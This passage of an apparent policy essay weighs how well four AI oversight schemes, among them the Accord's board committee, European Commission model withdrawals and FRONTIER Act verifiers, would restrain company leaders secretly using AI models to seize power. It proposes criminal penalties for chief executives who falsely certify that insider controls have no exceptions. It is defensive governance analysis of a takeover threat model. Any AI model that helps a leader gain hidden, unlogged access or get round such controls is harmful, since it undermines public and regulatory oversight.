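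None of the four AI schemes in the table has a comparable penalty. The Accord's board committee comes closest to supervising a chief executive, but it would have little power over leaders who control most of their company's votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Anthropic's founders. The European Commission could order a company to withdraw a model, but this would hurt a leader who wanted to use the model in secret less than one who wanted to sell it. Licensed verifiers would restrain a leader only if they examined the leader's own accounts and reported directly to the state, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might.

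Legislators could add a personal penalty without writing technical standards. A law could require the chief executive to certify each year that the company's insider controls apply to everyone, with no undisclosed exceptions, and make a knowingly false certificate a crime. Prosecutors would only have to prove that the executive knowingly lied, which is much easier than proving a plan to seize power, and they could bring charges while such a plan was still at an early stage. If the head of security also had to sign, they would have a strong reason to refuse requests for unlogged accounts.
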